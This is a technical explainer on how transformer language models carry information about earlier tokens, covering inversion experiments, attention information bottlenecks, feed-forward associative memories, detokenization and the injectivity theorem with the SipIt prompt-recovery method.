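Badger (2024) argues in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* that attention loses most of the information in the input. The evidence comes from attempts to reconstruct a text from a model's internal vectors. The procedure starts with random input embeddings and adjusts them by gradient descent until they produce the same vectors as the original text at a chosen layer. The pseudo-inverse of the embedding table is then used to turn the embeddings back into tokens.

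Badger's web page *Information between tokens* applies this method to attention by hiding part of the target. If the search uses only the vectors at later positions, it can recover an earlier token only from what attention has passed on. Badger tested trained Llama models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, mostly at the output of the first layer. The search didn't find the hidden tokens in any of them. For "This is a prompt sentence", with the first position hidden, the search on the 13-billion-parameter model recovered the last four words but returned a Chinese character for "This". For Llama-2 70B, none of the five best guesses for a hidden first token was right. Changing the measure of distance between vectors didn't help, nor did restricting the candidates to the words of one sentence.

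Recovery worked better in untrained models. With random weights and a width of 8,192, a single layer's output at the last position was enough to recover "Mario", "the" and "versus" from earlier in the prompt, though in the wrong places. Badger estimates that this kind of recovery works for about a fifth of random initialisations at a width of 4,096 and over four-fifths at 8,192. This fits the calculation for sums of tokens, because random weights tend to produce nearly equal attention. A wide vector can hold which tokens were summed, but not their order.

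The information may still be present in trained models even though the search failed to recover it. With one of five positions hidden, the search has to determine five embeddings from four vectors, and it may choose any embeddings, including ones that match no token. Many combinations can then reproduce the target, even if only one of them consists of real tokens. A search limited to real tokens might find that one. But the search faced the same difficulty in untrained models and partly succeeded, so training does seem to make hidden tokens harder to find by this method.

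The choice of hidden token may also matter. Most of the tests hid the first token or the first few, and heads often attend by default to the start of a text, where the value vectors are small.

Badger contrasts transformers with masked mixers, which replace attention with learned weights that stay the same for every text. The search recovered three hidden tokens perfectly in one small trained mixer, so the method can work on a trained model, at least when the mixing between positions is linear. In attention, softmax gives every permitted position a weight above zero, so in exact arithmetic, changing the token at any of them would normally change the output, if only slightly. This weakens Badger's theoretical argument that attention can't be invertible because tokens outside its focus can change without changing the output.

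A decoder trained for the task gets much better results. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the previous token from the vector at the current position in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. When the current token was the one-token subject of a factual statement, such as a name, the probes for Llama-2-7b were right nearly 100 per cent of the time. These statements follow short templates, so the previous token may be easier to guess than in ordinary text. Accuracy also fell sharply in early layers at the last token of names and words that span several tokens. Still, the result for one-token subjects is hard to reconcile with the view that attention generally fails to pass on a token's identity.

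### The information cost of attention writes

None of these experiments measures how many bits a head passes on. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, does so for image models by penalizing communication during training. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a position. Murphy trained versions of a small one, with a width of 192 and 36 heads, to sort images into 100 classes.

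Before a head's output reaches the stream, a small network converts it into a bell-shaped distribution and draws a random sample from it. A second network turns the sample back into an update for the stream. Training penalises the divergence between that distribution and a fixed standard one. If a head always produces the standard distribution, the divergence is zero and its samples carry no information about the image. The average divergence is an upper bound on the information that passes through. Training minimises the classification error plus this divergence multiplied by a factor β, so a higher β penalises each bit more heavily.

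Without attention, the model classified 69.2 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78.2 per cent for the unmodified version. Letting attention pass a total of about 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) per patch raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the information passed, so each further point required several times as much information.

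All 36 heads were active at β = 0.01, fourteen at β = 1, four at β = 4 and only one at β = 10, the highest penalty. That last head seemed to mark patches that resemble others in the same image. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, and the head's signal grew stronger as the number of copies rose from 4 to 64.

One nat is less than a tenth of the 17 bits needed to identify a Llama 3 token, so attention can evidently be useful without passing on the identity of what it reads. But these figures are weak evidence of how much a language model's heads transmit. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, and the image model can average evidence from all of them to choose one of 100 labels. A language model often has to reproduce an exact name or number from earlier in the text, and without attention it could predict the next token only from the current one.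 The experiment also measures how much information a model needs when training penalises communication, which ordinary training does not do. The conference version, *Transformers as Communication Systems*, adds models trained without labels, but they too work on images. Adding the same bottleneck to a language model could show whether previous-token heads need close to 17 bits per token, or only enough to distinguish the tokens in the current text.

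## How feed-forward layers recover a token from attention output

After attention adds its output, the residual stream vector at a position holds a mixture of the current token, whatever the heads copied from earlier positions, and the results of previous layers. This vector is the feed-forward layer's only input, so the layer can help later layers identify an earlier token but can't add information about the text that the vector lacks.

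This limit is called the data processing inequality. Let *X* be an earlier token, *Y* the stream just before the feed-forward layer and *Z* the stream just after it. There are two ways to break down the information that *Y* and *Z* together give about *X*:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The term *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) is the information *Z* adds about *X* once *Y* is known. It is zero because the layer computes *Z* from *Y* alone. The last term, *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't exceed *I*(*X*; *Y*).

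A feed-forward layer can also lose information. In the toy model, the vectors for the four possible second tokens still differ after attention, and the half bit is lost only when the feed-forward layer gives "cat" the same vector as "sat".

A feed-forward layer recovers a token by making information already in its input easier to read, not by gaining new information about the text. It can take a token that only an elaborate decoder could identify and make it readable with a single dot product. It can also suppress interference from other content and add knowledge from its weights, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. That knowledge gives later layers more information about the person, but not about which tokens were in the text.

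### Threshold decoding

The simplest design gives each token its own hidden unit. The unit for token *v* takes the dot product of the stream *s* with the token's direction $a_v$, subtracts a threshold θ, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The output weights then write a direction $c_v$ for every unit that is active:

$$\text{output} = \sum_v \mathrm{ReLU}(a_v \cdot s - \theta)\, c_v$$

Suppose attention averages ten Llama 3 tokens whose vectors point in random directions in all 4,096 dimensions. As calculated earlier, each of the ten scores about 0.10, and no other token scores much above 0.024. A threshold of 0.05 separates the two groups, so the units for the ten tokens each output about 0.05 and all the others output exactly zero.

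The hidden layer is now free of interference, but if the feed-forward layer writes all ten token directions back to the stream, they overlap again and interfere with each other as much as before. The noisy original also stays in the stream unless the layer cancels it. The benefit is greater when the layer writes back only some of the tokens. If one token has an attention weight of 0.5 and nine others have 0.056 each, a threshold of 0.25 lets only the main token through, and the layer writes only that token's direction.

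The example also depends on how much else is in the stream. The average of ten tokens has a length of about 0.32. If unrelated content spread over all dimensions has a length above about 0.58, less than twice that of the average, it pushes the largest interference above 0.05. Several heads also have to supply the average together, because in a single head's 128 dimensions the interference would exceed the signal.

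*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the width at which threshold units begin to work. It assumes random directions and a random set of *k* items out of *m*, where both *k* and *m*/*k* grow indefinitely. For units that each detect one token, with the threshold at half the signal, the formula gives a width of 8*k* ln *m*. This agrees with the earlier limit of 43 tokens at a width of 4,096. Ten tokens would need a width of about 940, or about 490 with the best threshold. Both widths are smaller than that of any Llama 3 model.

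### When a linear map is enough

A layer doesn't need a threshold if it only has to move tokens into new directions, for example to mark them as previous tokens. A rotation of the space does this without adding interference.

A linear map can't make a token readable by a linear probe if it wasn't already, because applying a probe $p$ to $Ws$ gives the same score as applying the probe $W^\top p$ to $s$. A linear map is still useful when the next component has fixed weights, as the unembedding does, because it can move a token into the directions that component uses.

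A harder task is to link each token to an arbitrary partner, as a table of countries and capitals does. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe a weight matrix that does this as an associative memory:

$$W = \sum_v c_v a_v^\top$$

Each term responds to one input direction $a_v$ and writes one output direction $c_v$. Given a token's input direction, the matrix returns the matching output direction at strength 1, plus small amounts of all the others. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens at a width of 4,096, with random directions, this interference is typically √128,256/4,096, or 0.087. The largest interference across the vocabulary is about 0.42, so the correct output direction still scores highest.

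When the input contains several tokens, the interference grows with the square root of their number. It stays below the signal for up to five tokens. When the input contains ten tokens on average, the largest interference is 1.3 times the signal, so the linear memory fails, although threshold units with the same directions would succeed.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a linear memory of width *d* can store *N* links if *d*² exceeds *N* by a factor that grows only as a power of log *N*. The proof assumes that directions are random and that every input has a different output. At a width of 4,096, *d*² is 16.8 million, 131 times the size of Llama 3's vocabulary.

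Training can produce such matrices. Bietti and colleagues show that each gradient descent step on a single weight matrix adds terms of the form $c_v a_v^\top$. They also trained a simplified two-layer transformer on sequences drawn from 65 characters, with fixed random embeddings and a linear feed-forward layer. They report that its trained weights came close to the associative memories they had constructed by hand.

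Linearity becomes a real limitation when the answer depends on a combination of tokens. A linear map turns the sum of two tokens into the sum of their separate outputs, so it can't give the pair a new output of its own. If *f* is linear, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

A linear map that gives both basketball players a high score for "basketball" must therefore also give at least one of the invented names a high score.

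### Fewer units than tokens

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) constructs a feed-forward layer with one hidden unit per token. Each unit's input weights are its token's embedding, and its output weights store the log-probabilities of the tokens that can follow. This works for a small vocabulary, but a feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B has only 14,336 hidden units for 128,256 tokens, or about one for every nine tokens.

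Tokens can share units. Suppose each token is assigned ten units at random, so that about 89 tokens share each unit, and the unit's input weights are the sum of those tokens' directions. If the stream holds one token at strength 1, each of that token's units receives a signal of 1. The directions of the other tokens sharing a unit add interference, typically about √89/64, or 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, all ten of the token's units fire, along with about five others. Other tokens rarely have more than two active units.

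Each active unit writes the output directions of all the tokens it serves. The correct token's direction therefore receives ten contributions, while about 1,300 others typically receive one each. Even when the overlaps between directions are included, the correct token scores 10 and no other token scores much above 4.

This particular scheme works when the attention output carries one token, but not when it averages ten. The interference is then √10 times larger relative to each signal, and about 2,000 units fire by mistake.

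Nichani and colleagues prove more generally that a feed-forward memory with *m* hidden units can store *N* links if *md* exceeds *N*, again up to logarithmic factors. Capacity therefore depends on the number of weights rather than the number of units. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has *md* = 58.7 million, about 458 times the vocabulary size, although the theorem's unknown constants could reduce that margin considerably.

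Their construction uses random input weights and chooses the output weights so that the layer approximates

$$\sum_v c_v\,(a_v \cdot s)^q$$

where *q* is a whole number. A power suppresses small overlaps much as a threshold does. An overlap of 0.076 falls to 0.0004 when cubed, while a perfect match stays at 1. When Nichani and colleagues trained small memories to return the token they were given, the number of tokens stored with at least 99 per cent accuracy grew roughly in proportion to *d*² for linear memories and *md* for feed-forward ones.

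Llama's feed-forward layers may be better described as raising scores to a power than as applying a threshold. They have no bias terms, so a unit has no threshold of its own. Each unit computes two dot products, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the results. If both dot products use the same token's direction, the output for small inputs is roughly proportional to the square of that token's score. Squaring increases the ratio between a signal of 0.10 and an interference of 0.024 from about 4 to about 17.

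### Combining tokens

A second theorem by Nichani and colleagues covers facts that depend on two tokens. The text contains a subject (such as George Washington), a relation (such as birth year), and many irrelevant tokens. Attention selects the subject and the relation and adds their directions. The feed-forward layer then maps the sum to the answer, 1732.

They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every such question correctly if its feed-forward layer has more weights than there are facts, up to logarithmic factors. The combined width of the heads must also exceed the number of subjects and relations, and the number of hidden units must exceed the number of facts that share any one answer. The proof assumes random embeddings, a high-degree polynomial activation function, and a separate set of possible answers for each relation.

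The feed-forward layer isn't necessary for this task. In another construction from the same paper, the value-output maps turn the subject into the sum of all answers about it, and the relation into the sum of all answers of that type. Only the correct answer appears in both sums, so it scores highest. Everything before the final comparison of scores is linear in the selected tokens. In experiments with small transformers, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights, and feed-forward and attention weights could partly replace each other.

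Detecting combinations doesn't require much width. Li and colleagues consider a network that has to report, for every pair of items, whether both are present. The following widths are calculated from their formulas for 10 tokens out of 128,256, although ten is a small number for formulas that describe a limit:

| Requirement | Threshold midway between one and two tokens | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
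| Average number of errors close to zero | 2,250 | 1,390 |
| No errors in nearly all cases | 1,960 | 1,270 |

The two requirements differ because errors come in groups. If an absent token happens to overlap strongly with the vector, many pairs that include it can give false alarms at once. This is rare, but each case produces enough errors to raise the average.

All four widths are below 4,096, but the network needs a unit for each pair of tokens, and Llama 3's vocabulary has 8.2 billion pairs. The number of units is therefore a tighter limit than the width of the residual stream.

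Adler and Shavit (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* how far sharing can reduce that number. For a broad class of tasks that includes logical operations on pairs, a network with *n* neurons can compute at most *O*(*n*²/log *n*) features. They also give a construction that nearly reaches this limit. If we ignore the unknown constant, 14,336 neurons could compute about 21 million features. One layer therefore can't detect every pair of tokens, but it might detect the millions of names and phrases that matter most. Representing features without computing them takes far fewer neurons, since the number that fit can grow exponentially with the width.

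Errors can also build up when one computation feeds the next. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions that deal with this. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the accumulated error, and their construction can emulate logical circuits about *d*^1.5 wide. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, and their capacity grows almost as *d*². At a width of *d* = 4,096, *d*^1.5 is about 262,000 and *d*² is about 16.8 million. Shi and colleagues caution that the choice between approximate and exact readout doesn't by itself explain why published bounds differ.

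These results show what suitable weights could do, but not whether training finds such weights. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a small network with fewer neurons than the 100 features it had to process. When trained on squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and the rest not at all. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons between features. The best solution without sharing had 26 times as much loss. The training objective can therefore affect whether a network shares neurons, and language models are trained on neither of these two objectives.

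### Key-value memories in trained models

It became common to describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories after *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied that description to a trained language model. A hidden unit's input weights are its key, which determines what the unit responds to. Its output weights are its value, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the unit's activation.

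Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 hidden units per layer. They picked 160 units at random, found the 25 text passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic. The top 25 passages may make a unit look more selective than it is, because a shared unit also responds more weakly to many other texts.

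The values fit this account less well. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embeddings to find the token it favoured most, then checked whether that token came next in the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding unit. Agreement was close to zero in the first ten layers and reached only 3.5 per cent in the upper ones, though that is far above chance. The lower layers may use directions that can't be decoded with the output embeddings. The test only measures how well the values predict the next token, so it can't show whether lower layers recover earlier tokens.

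A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's units. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single unit. A layer's output is therefore usually a blend of hundreds of values, as it would be with shared units, rather than a single looked-up entry.

Intervention experiments provide evidence that models use feed-forward layers to recall facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that the middle feed-forward layers decisively affected factual predictions when they processed the tokens that name the subject.

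### Joining the tokens of a name

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied such a lookup in its *Fact Finding* series (2023). The team chose athletes with two-token names and examined how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, determines which of three sports each one plays. Either name alone is often not enough to tell, so the model has to combine them.

At the surname, early attention heads add a vector for the first name to the surname's vector. The team showed that feed-forward layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) can turn this sum into a linear representation of the sport. With only these layers, accuracy was 86 per cent on a filtered set of names. The input to these layers is therefore much like the sums in the constructions above, but the weights come from ordinary training.

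The team's simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons join the names in a single step. A neuron shared by two players might fire for either "Michael" or "Tim" together with either "Jordan" or "Duncan". It would also fire for "Tim Jordan", but each player would have a different set of neurons, so the errors would cancel and the correct facts would add up. Three predictions of this hypothesis failed.

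If the names combine in a single step, the five layers should work without using each other's results. The team replaced the signal from one layer to another with its average value, and performance dropped significantly, especially when the signal came from layer 2. This alone isn't conclusive, because layer 2 might change all tokens in some fixed way that later layers rely on, without combining any of them.

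The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, because these facts all depend on the same pair of names. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and disabled neurons one at a time. The effects of disabling each neuron were almost uncorrelated between facts. The only exception was a moderate correlation between two dates, the year of his NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances.

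The last prediction was that neurons with a direct effect on the answer compute the combination themselves. To test this, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the separate names would suggest. If *A* stands for "the first name is Michael", *B* for "the surname is Jordan" and *E* for the neuron's average activation, the measure is

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

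This measure is 0 for a linear response, 1 for a perfect AND and −1 for an OR. The team compared it before and after each neuron's nonlinear function to separate neurons that compute an AND from those that amplify one computed earlier. For the median athlete, new ANDs with a direct effect accounted for only about 23 per cent of the total. They warned that the test involved many subjective choices, but the result agrees with the evidence that the layers build on each other.

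An alternative hypothesis, "hash and lookup", is that early layers give each full name a vector unrelated to those of other names, even names that share a token, and later layers use that vector to look up the facts. This would solve the problem a linear map has with Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

The evidence is mixed. The team measured how far each layer's output departs from the equation for linear maps, on a scale from 0, where the equation holds, to 100 per cent, where swapped names are as unrelated to the originals as any other names. Most layers scored 60 to 70 per cent, compared with 20 to 40 per cent when the team shuffled the layers' weights. Training therefore seems to have made these layers better at separating sums into their parts.

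But pure hashing would treat known and unknown names alike, and the layers had larger outputs for known ones. The player's sport also became gradually easier to read across the layers, instead of appearing suddenly at a lookup stage. Even the sum of the two name vectors was enough to predict the sport with 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. One neuron in layer 5 responded mainly to baseball players, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. The team concluded that a partial form of hash and lookup was plausible but very hard to disprove, and that they had mostly failed to work out the mechanism.

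### Split words

Tokenizers often split words into pieces, and early layers seem to put the pieces back together, a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2022 and describes it as a hypothesis about the first stage of processing. When Google DeepMind removed all but the last five tokens from ordinary text, vectors in early layers changed much less than those in later layers. Early layers therefore work mainly, but not only, on nearby tokens.

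Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward layer. They artificially split words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then compared two vectors from near the end of the network, one at the last piece and one for the intact word. Their cosine similarity (the same measure as overlap) was 0.91 for "poor", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

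To find the cause, the researchers copied one component's output from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53 per cent of the gap. When the words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent, while copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the current one.

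The signal from attention is weak. The outputs of the three most important heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. If Llama 2's 32,000 token embeddings were random, the highest similarity with an unrelated token would be about 0.071. Comparing the attention output with the embedding table would therefore often give the wrong word. The feed-forward layer can do better because it also receives the current piece of the word and has learned which words the pieces form.

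Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4. Similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor approached 1, and then declined. They conclude that this rules out lookup of discrete key-value entries. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it changes the size of the output after the hidden units have responded. A layer with sharp thresholds would produce a similar curve. A better test would vary the strength of the attention signal entering the layer.

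They found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary or similar position encoding needed fewer layers than those that add a learned position vector. Words split into more pieces needed more layers. In Llama-2-7B, two-piece words were 80 per cent complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. The method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it can't show whether rare words and names that always span several tokens work the same way.

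Here the model recovers the word, not the earlier piece. Once the stream represents "poor", the fact that the text contained "po" may no longer be useful to later layers, and Feucht and colleagues found with probes that such information becomes harder to read.

Models also use the recovered word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave models text split into single characters and removed the recovered words' contribution from the residual stream. Task performance dropped substantially when the removal began in the early layers where the words first become readable. This is stronger evidence that models use the words than being able to decode them, though removing a word's direction may also damage other content that overlaps with it.

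### Copying without a feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer can interfere when a model only has to repeat an earlier token. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing a trigger token. Half the time, the trigger was followed by a token specific to that sequence, and otherwise by a generic token that was the same in every sequence. To predict the specific token, the model had to find it earlier in the text.

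The full model gave the generic token a probability of about one half, as it was trained to do. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the specific token with a probability of about 0.98. Attention copied the specific token in a form the unembedding could decode, and the feed-forward layer stored the link between the trigger and the generic token.

They saw a similar effect in Pythia-1B, where they simplified a feed-forward weight matrix instead of removing a whole layer. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. "Spain" doesn't occur in the prompt, so the model isn't copying it, but here too the removed weights had favoured a common word over a more specific one.

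## Whether a hidden state determines the prompt

A feed-forward layer can't restore a token that the stream has lost, so it matters whether trained models lose tokens. The toy model does, because it gives "the cat" and "the sat" the same final vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that such collisions have probability zero in models that start from random weights. In exact arithmetic, the final vector alone would identify the whole prompt.

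### The injectivity theorem

The theorem is about the final-layer vector at the last position, which alone determines the next-token prediction. It applies to all prompts up to a fixed maximum length and has three premises.

- The vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near every point a power series equals it exactly. Polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic. So is layer normalisation, because it adds a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Sums, products and compositions of such functions are real-analytic too, and a transformer is built from them.
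- The initial weights come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, so no exact value has a positive probability.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For two different prompts *s* and *s*′, the proof considers the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of all the weights θ:

$$f(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

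The prompts collide when *f* is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight, these zeros are isolated points, like those of a sine wave. With two weights, they typically form curves in a plane. A random draw from a distribution with a density has probability zero of landing on such a set.

One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that *f* isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues make the layers add nothing, so the last vector is the last token's embedding plus a position vector. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy the token there into the last vector. There are finitely many possible prompts, and so finitely many pairs,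 and finitely many sets with zero volume have zero volume together.

Training could create collisions with positive probability only if a gradient step mapped a region of parameter space with positive volume to a set with zero volume. A step is locally invertible wherever the determinant of its derivative matrix is nonzero. This determinant is a real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere, so the set where it is zero has zero volume.

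The collision in the toy model depends on exact, hand-picked weights. If its attention matrices turned (*x*, *y*) into (0, 2.01*x*) instead of (0, 2*x*), "the cat" would end at about (−1, 1.01), while "the sat" would stay at (−1, 1).

### Where the premises fail

Quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid, isn't analytic. Its output stays constant over whole intervals, so two prompts can collide for a set of weights with nonzero volume. ReLU isn't analytic either, because it is zero for every negative input but not everywhere. The proof's first premise therefore fails for ReLU models, but they don't necessarily have collisions, since the residual connection may carry the difference between two prompts. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, suggests that a similar argument could cover ReLU but doesn't develop it.

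Tying parameters can break the second premise. If two tokens are forced to share an embedding, the weights are restricted to a set with zero volume, and prompts that differ only in which of the two tokens they use produce the same hidden states. The common practice of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding is less serious, because each token still has its own row.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove their result for gradient descent, including on small batches of data, but developers usually train language models with Adam. Von Strauss extends the proof to any update rule that doesn't shrink a region of parameter space to zero volume, and argues that Adam normally qualifies. The proof doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, which are both common.

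The argument for prompts of different lengths also doesn't cover rotary models, because it relies on a position vector added to the embedding, which they don't have. Suppose a rotary model's prompt is one token repeated *n* times. Every position starts with the same vector, so every position also has the same value vector. Attention weights add up to 1, so their weighted average is that same value vector for any *n*. The feed-forward layer applies the same function at every position, so the vectors remain identical, and the same reasoning holds at each later layer. The last vector is therefore the same whether the token is given once or twice, whatever the model's parameters.

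This is compatible with von Strauss's version of the theorem, which says that at each layer either some pair of prompts collides for all weights or almost all weights separate every pair. Llama models avoid this particular collision because their prompts normally begin with a start-of-text token, whose share of the attention changes with *n*.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The smallest distances were:

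| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth mainly because the vectors get longer. Von Strauss found that in Llama and Qwen models, the distances divided by the average vector length stay roughly constant across layers.

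The sample is so small that it reveals little about how much information the vectors keep. Five billion pairs is about 2³², so we would expect a collision among random pairs only if the vectors kept no more than about 32 bits. If each prompt received a random 51-bit code, enough to identify three Llama 3 tokens, only about one such test in 450,000 would find a collision.

For a more demanding test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose last vectors had the closest neighbours, extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared the resulting last vectors. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. This is ten times the 34 billion pairs of single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which suggests that they compared only continuations of the same prompt, although the same procedure would give only about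 12.6 billion pairs for GPT-2's smaller vocabulary. If so, the prompts in each pair differ only in their last token, whose embedding is the starting point of the vector they compared. Pairs that end in the same words and differ much earlier would be a harder test.

They also found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. They say that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance, but with 4-bit weights this was true of only one of the three models they compared with full-precision versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the distance rose only from 1.274 to 2.281. Rounding the weights is also a weaker test than rounding the output vectors themselves, because it doesn't make the vectors' values equally coarse.

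### Recovering a prompt with SipIt

Injectivity guarantees that the right prompt is the only match, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. It relies on each vector depending only on the tokens up to its position.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SipIt first runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" separately and compares each result with the stored vector at position one. Only "a" matches. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares each result with the stored vector at position two. This time "a b" matches. The search takes at most six trials. For a prompt of *T* tokens, it takes at most *T*·|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size.

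With only the last vector, SipIt couldn't identify the first token before moving on to the second, so a search would have to consider all nine two-token prompts. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary, SipIt needs at most about a million trials when it has the vector at every position, while a search using only the last vector would have to consider about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

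SipIt usually needs far fewer trials than the maximum because it uses gradients to choose promising tokens. On 100 20-token prompts for GPT-2 Small, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. On 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, in an average of 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama. For Llama, it tried about 270 candidates per position.

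SipIt tolerates errors in a stored vector of up to half the smallest distance between two candidates' vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues cite the 4-bit results as evidence of this tolerance, but if SipIt runs its candidates through the same 4-bit model, the rounding affects the stored vector and the candidates' vectors equally and adds no noise.

These results are strong evidence that the text of a prompt can be recovered from stored hidden states. They reveal little about how much information a vector can hold, because each vector only has to distinguish the candidate tokens for its own position. That takes at most 17 bits for Llama 3, and the rest of the prompt comes from the earlier vectors.

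### Finite precision

The storage bound implies that if a model's vectors each hold 4,096 16-bit numbers, some different prompts longer than about 3,862 tokens must produce the same vector. There are more than 2^104,000 possible 10,000-token prompts for every possible vector.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real numbers have unlimited digits. A single real number can identify a whole prompt if the prompt's token numbers are written in order after the decimal point, with six digits for each. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 60,000 digits, but a bfloat16 number has only two or three significant digits. In exact arithmetic, an injective model's last vector would carry the full entropy of a prompt of any length, so injectivity doesn't determine how many bits a vector holds in practice.

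The theorem doesn't strictly apply to any model on a computer. A computer can represent only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has zero volume, so the theorem doesn't rule out that all of them have collisions. It is still a good reason to expect accidental collisions to be rare, but experiments have to confirm this.

Sampling is unlikely to find the collisions that the counting argument guarantees. If long prompts were spread evenly over all 2^65,536 possible vectors, a random pair would match with probability 2^−65,536. Even if each vector held only the 4,541 bits that Kuratov and colleagues measured in vectors crammed with text, the probability would be about 2^−4,541. Nearly all the prompts in the count are also meaningless strings that don't appear in ordinary text.

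Von Strauss shows how coarse rounding can be before it creates collisions. If the smallest distance between any two vectors in a set is *m*, moving each vector by less than *m*/2 can't make two of them equal. Rounding to a grid of step δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and so the whole vector by at most √*d*·δ/2. There can be no collisions if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt d}$$

For the table's final-layer distance of 0.62 and a width of 4,096, any step below 0.0097 is safe for those prompts. A larger step may also be safe, since the formula assumes the worst case.

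To test this, von Strauss ran up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts through Llama and Qwen models and rounded the stored vectors. No vectors collided exactly in bfloat16 or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers.

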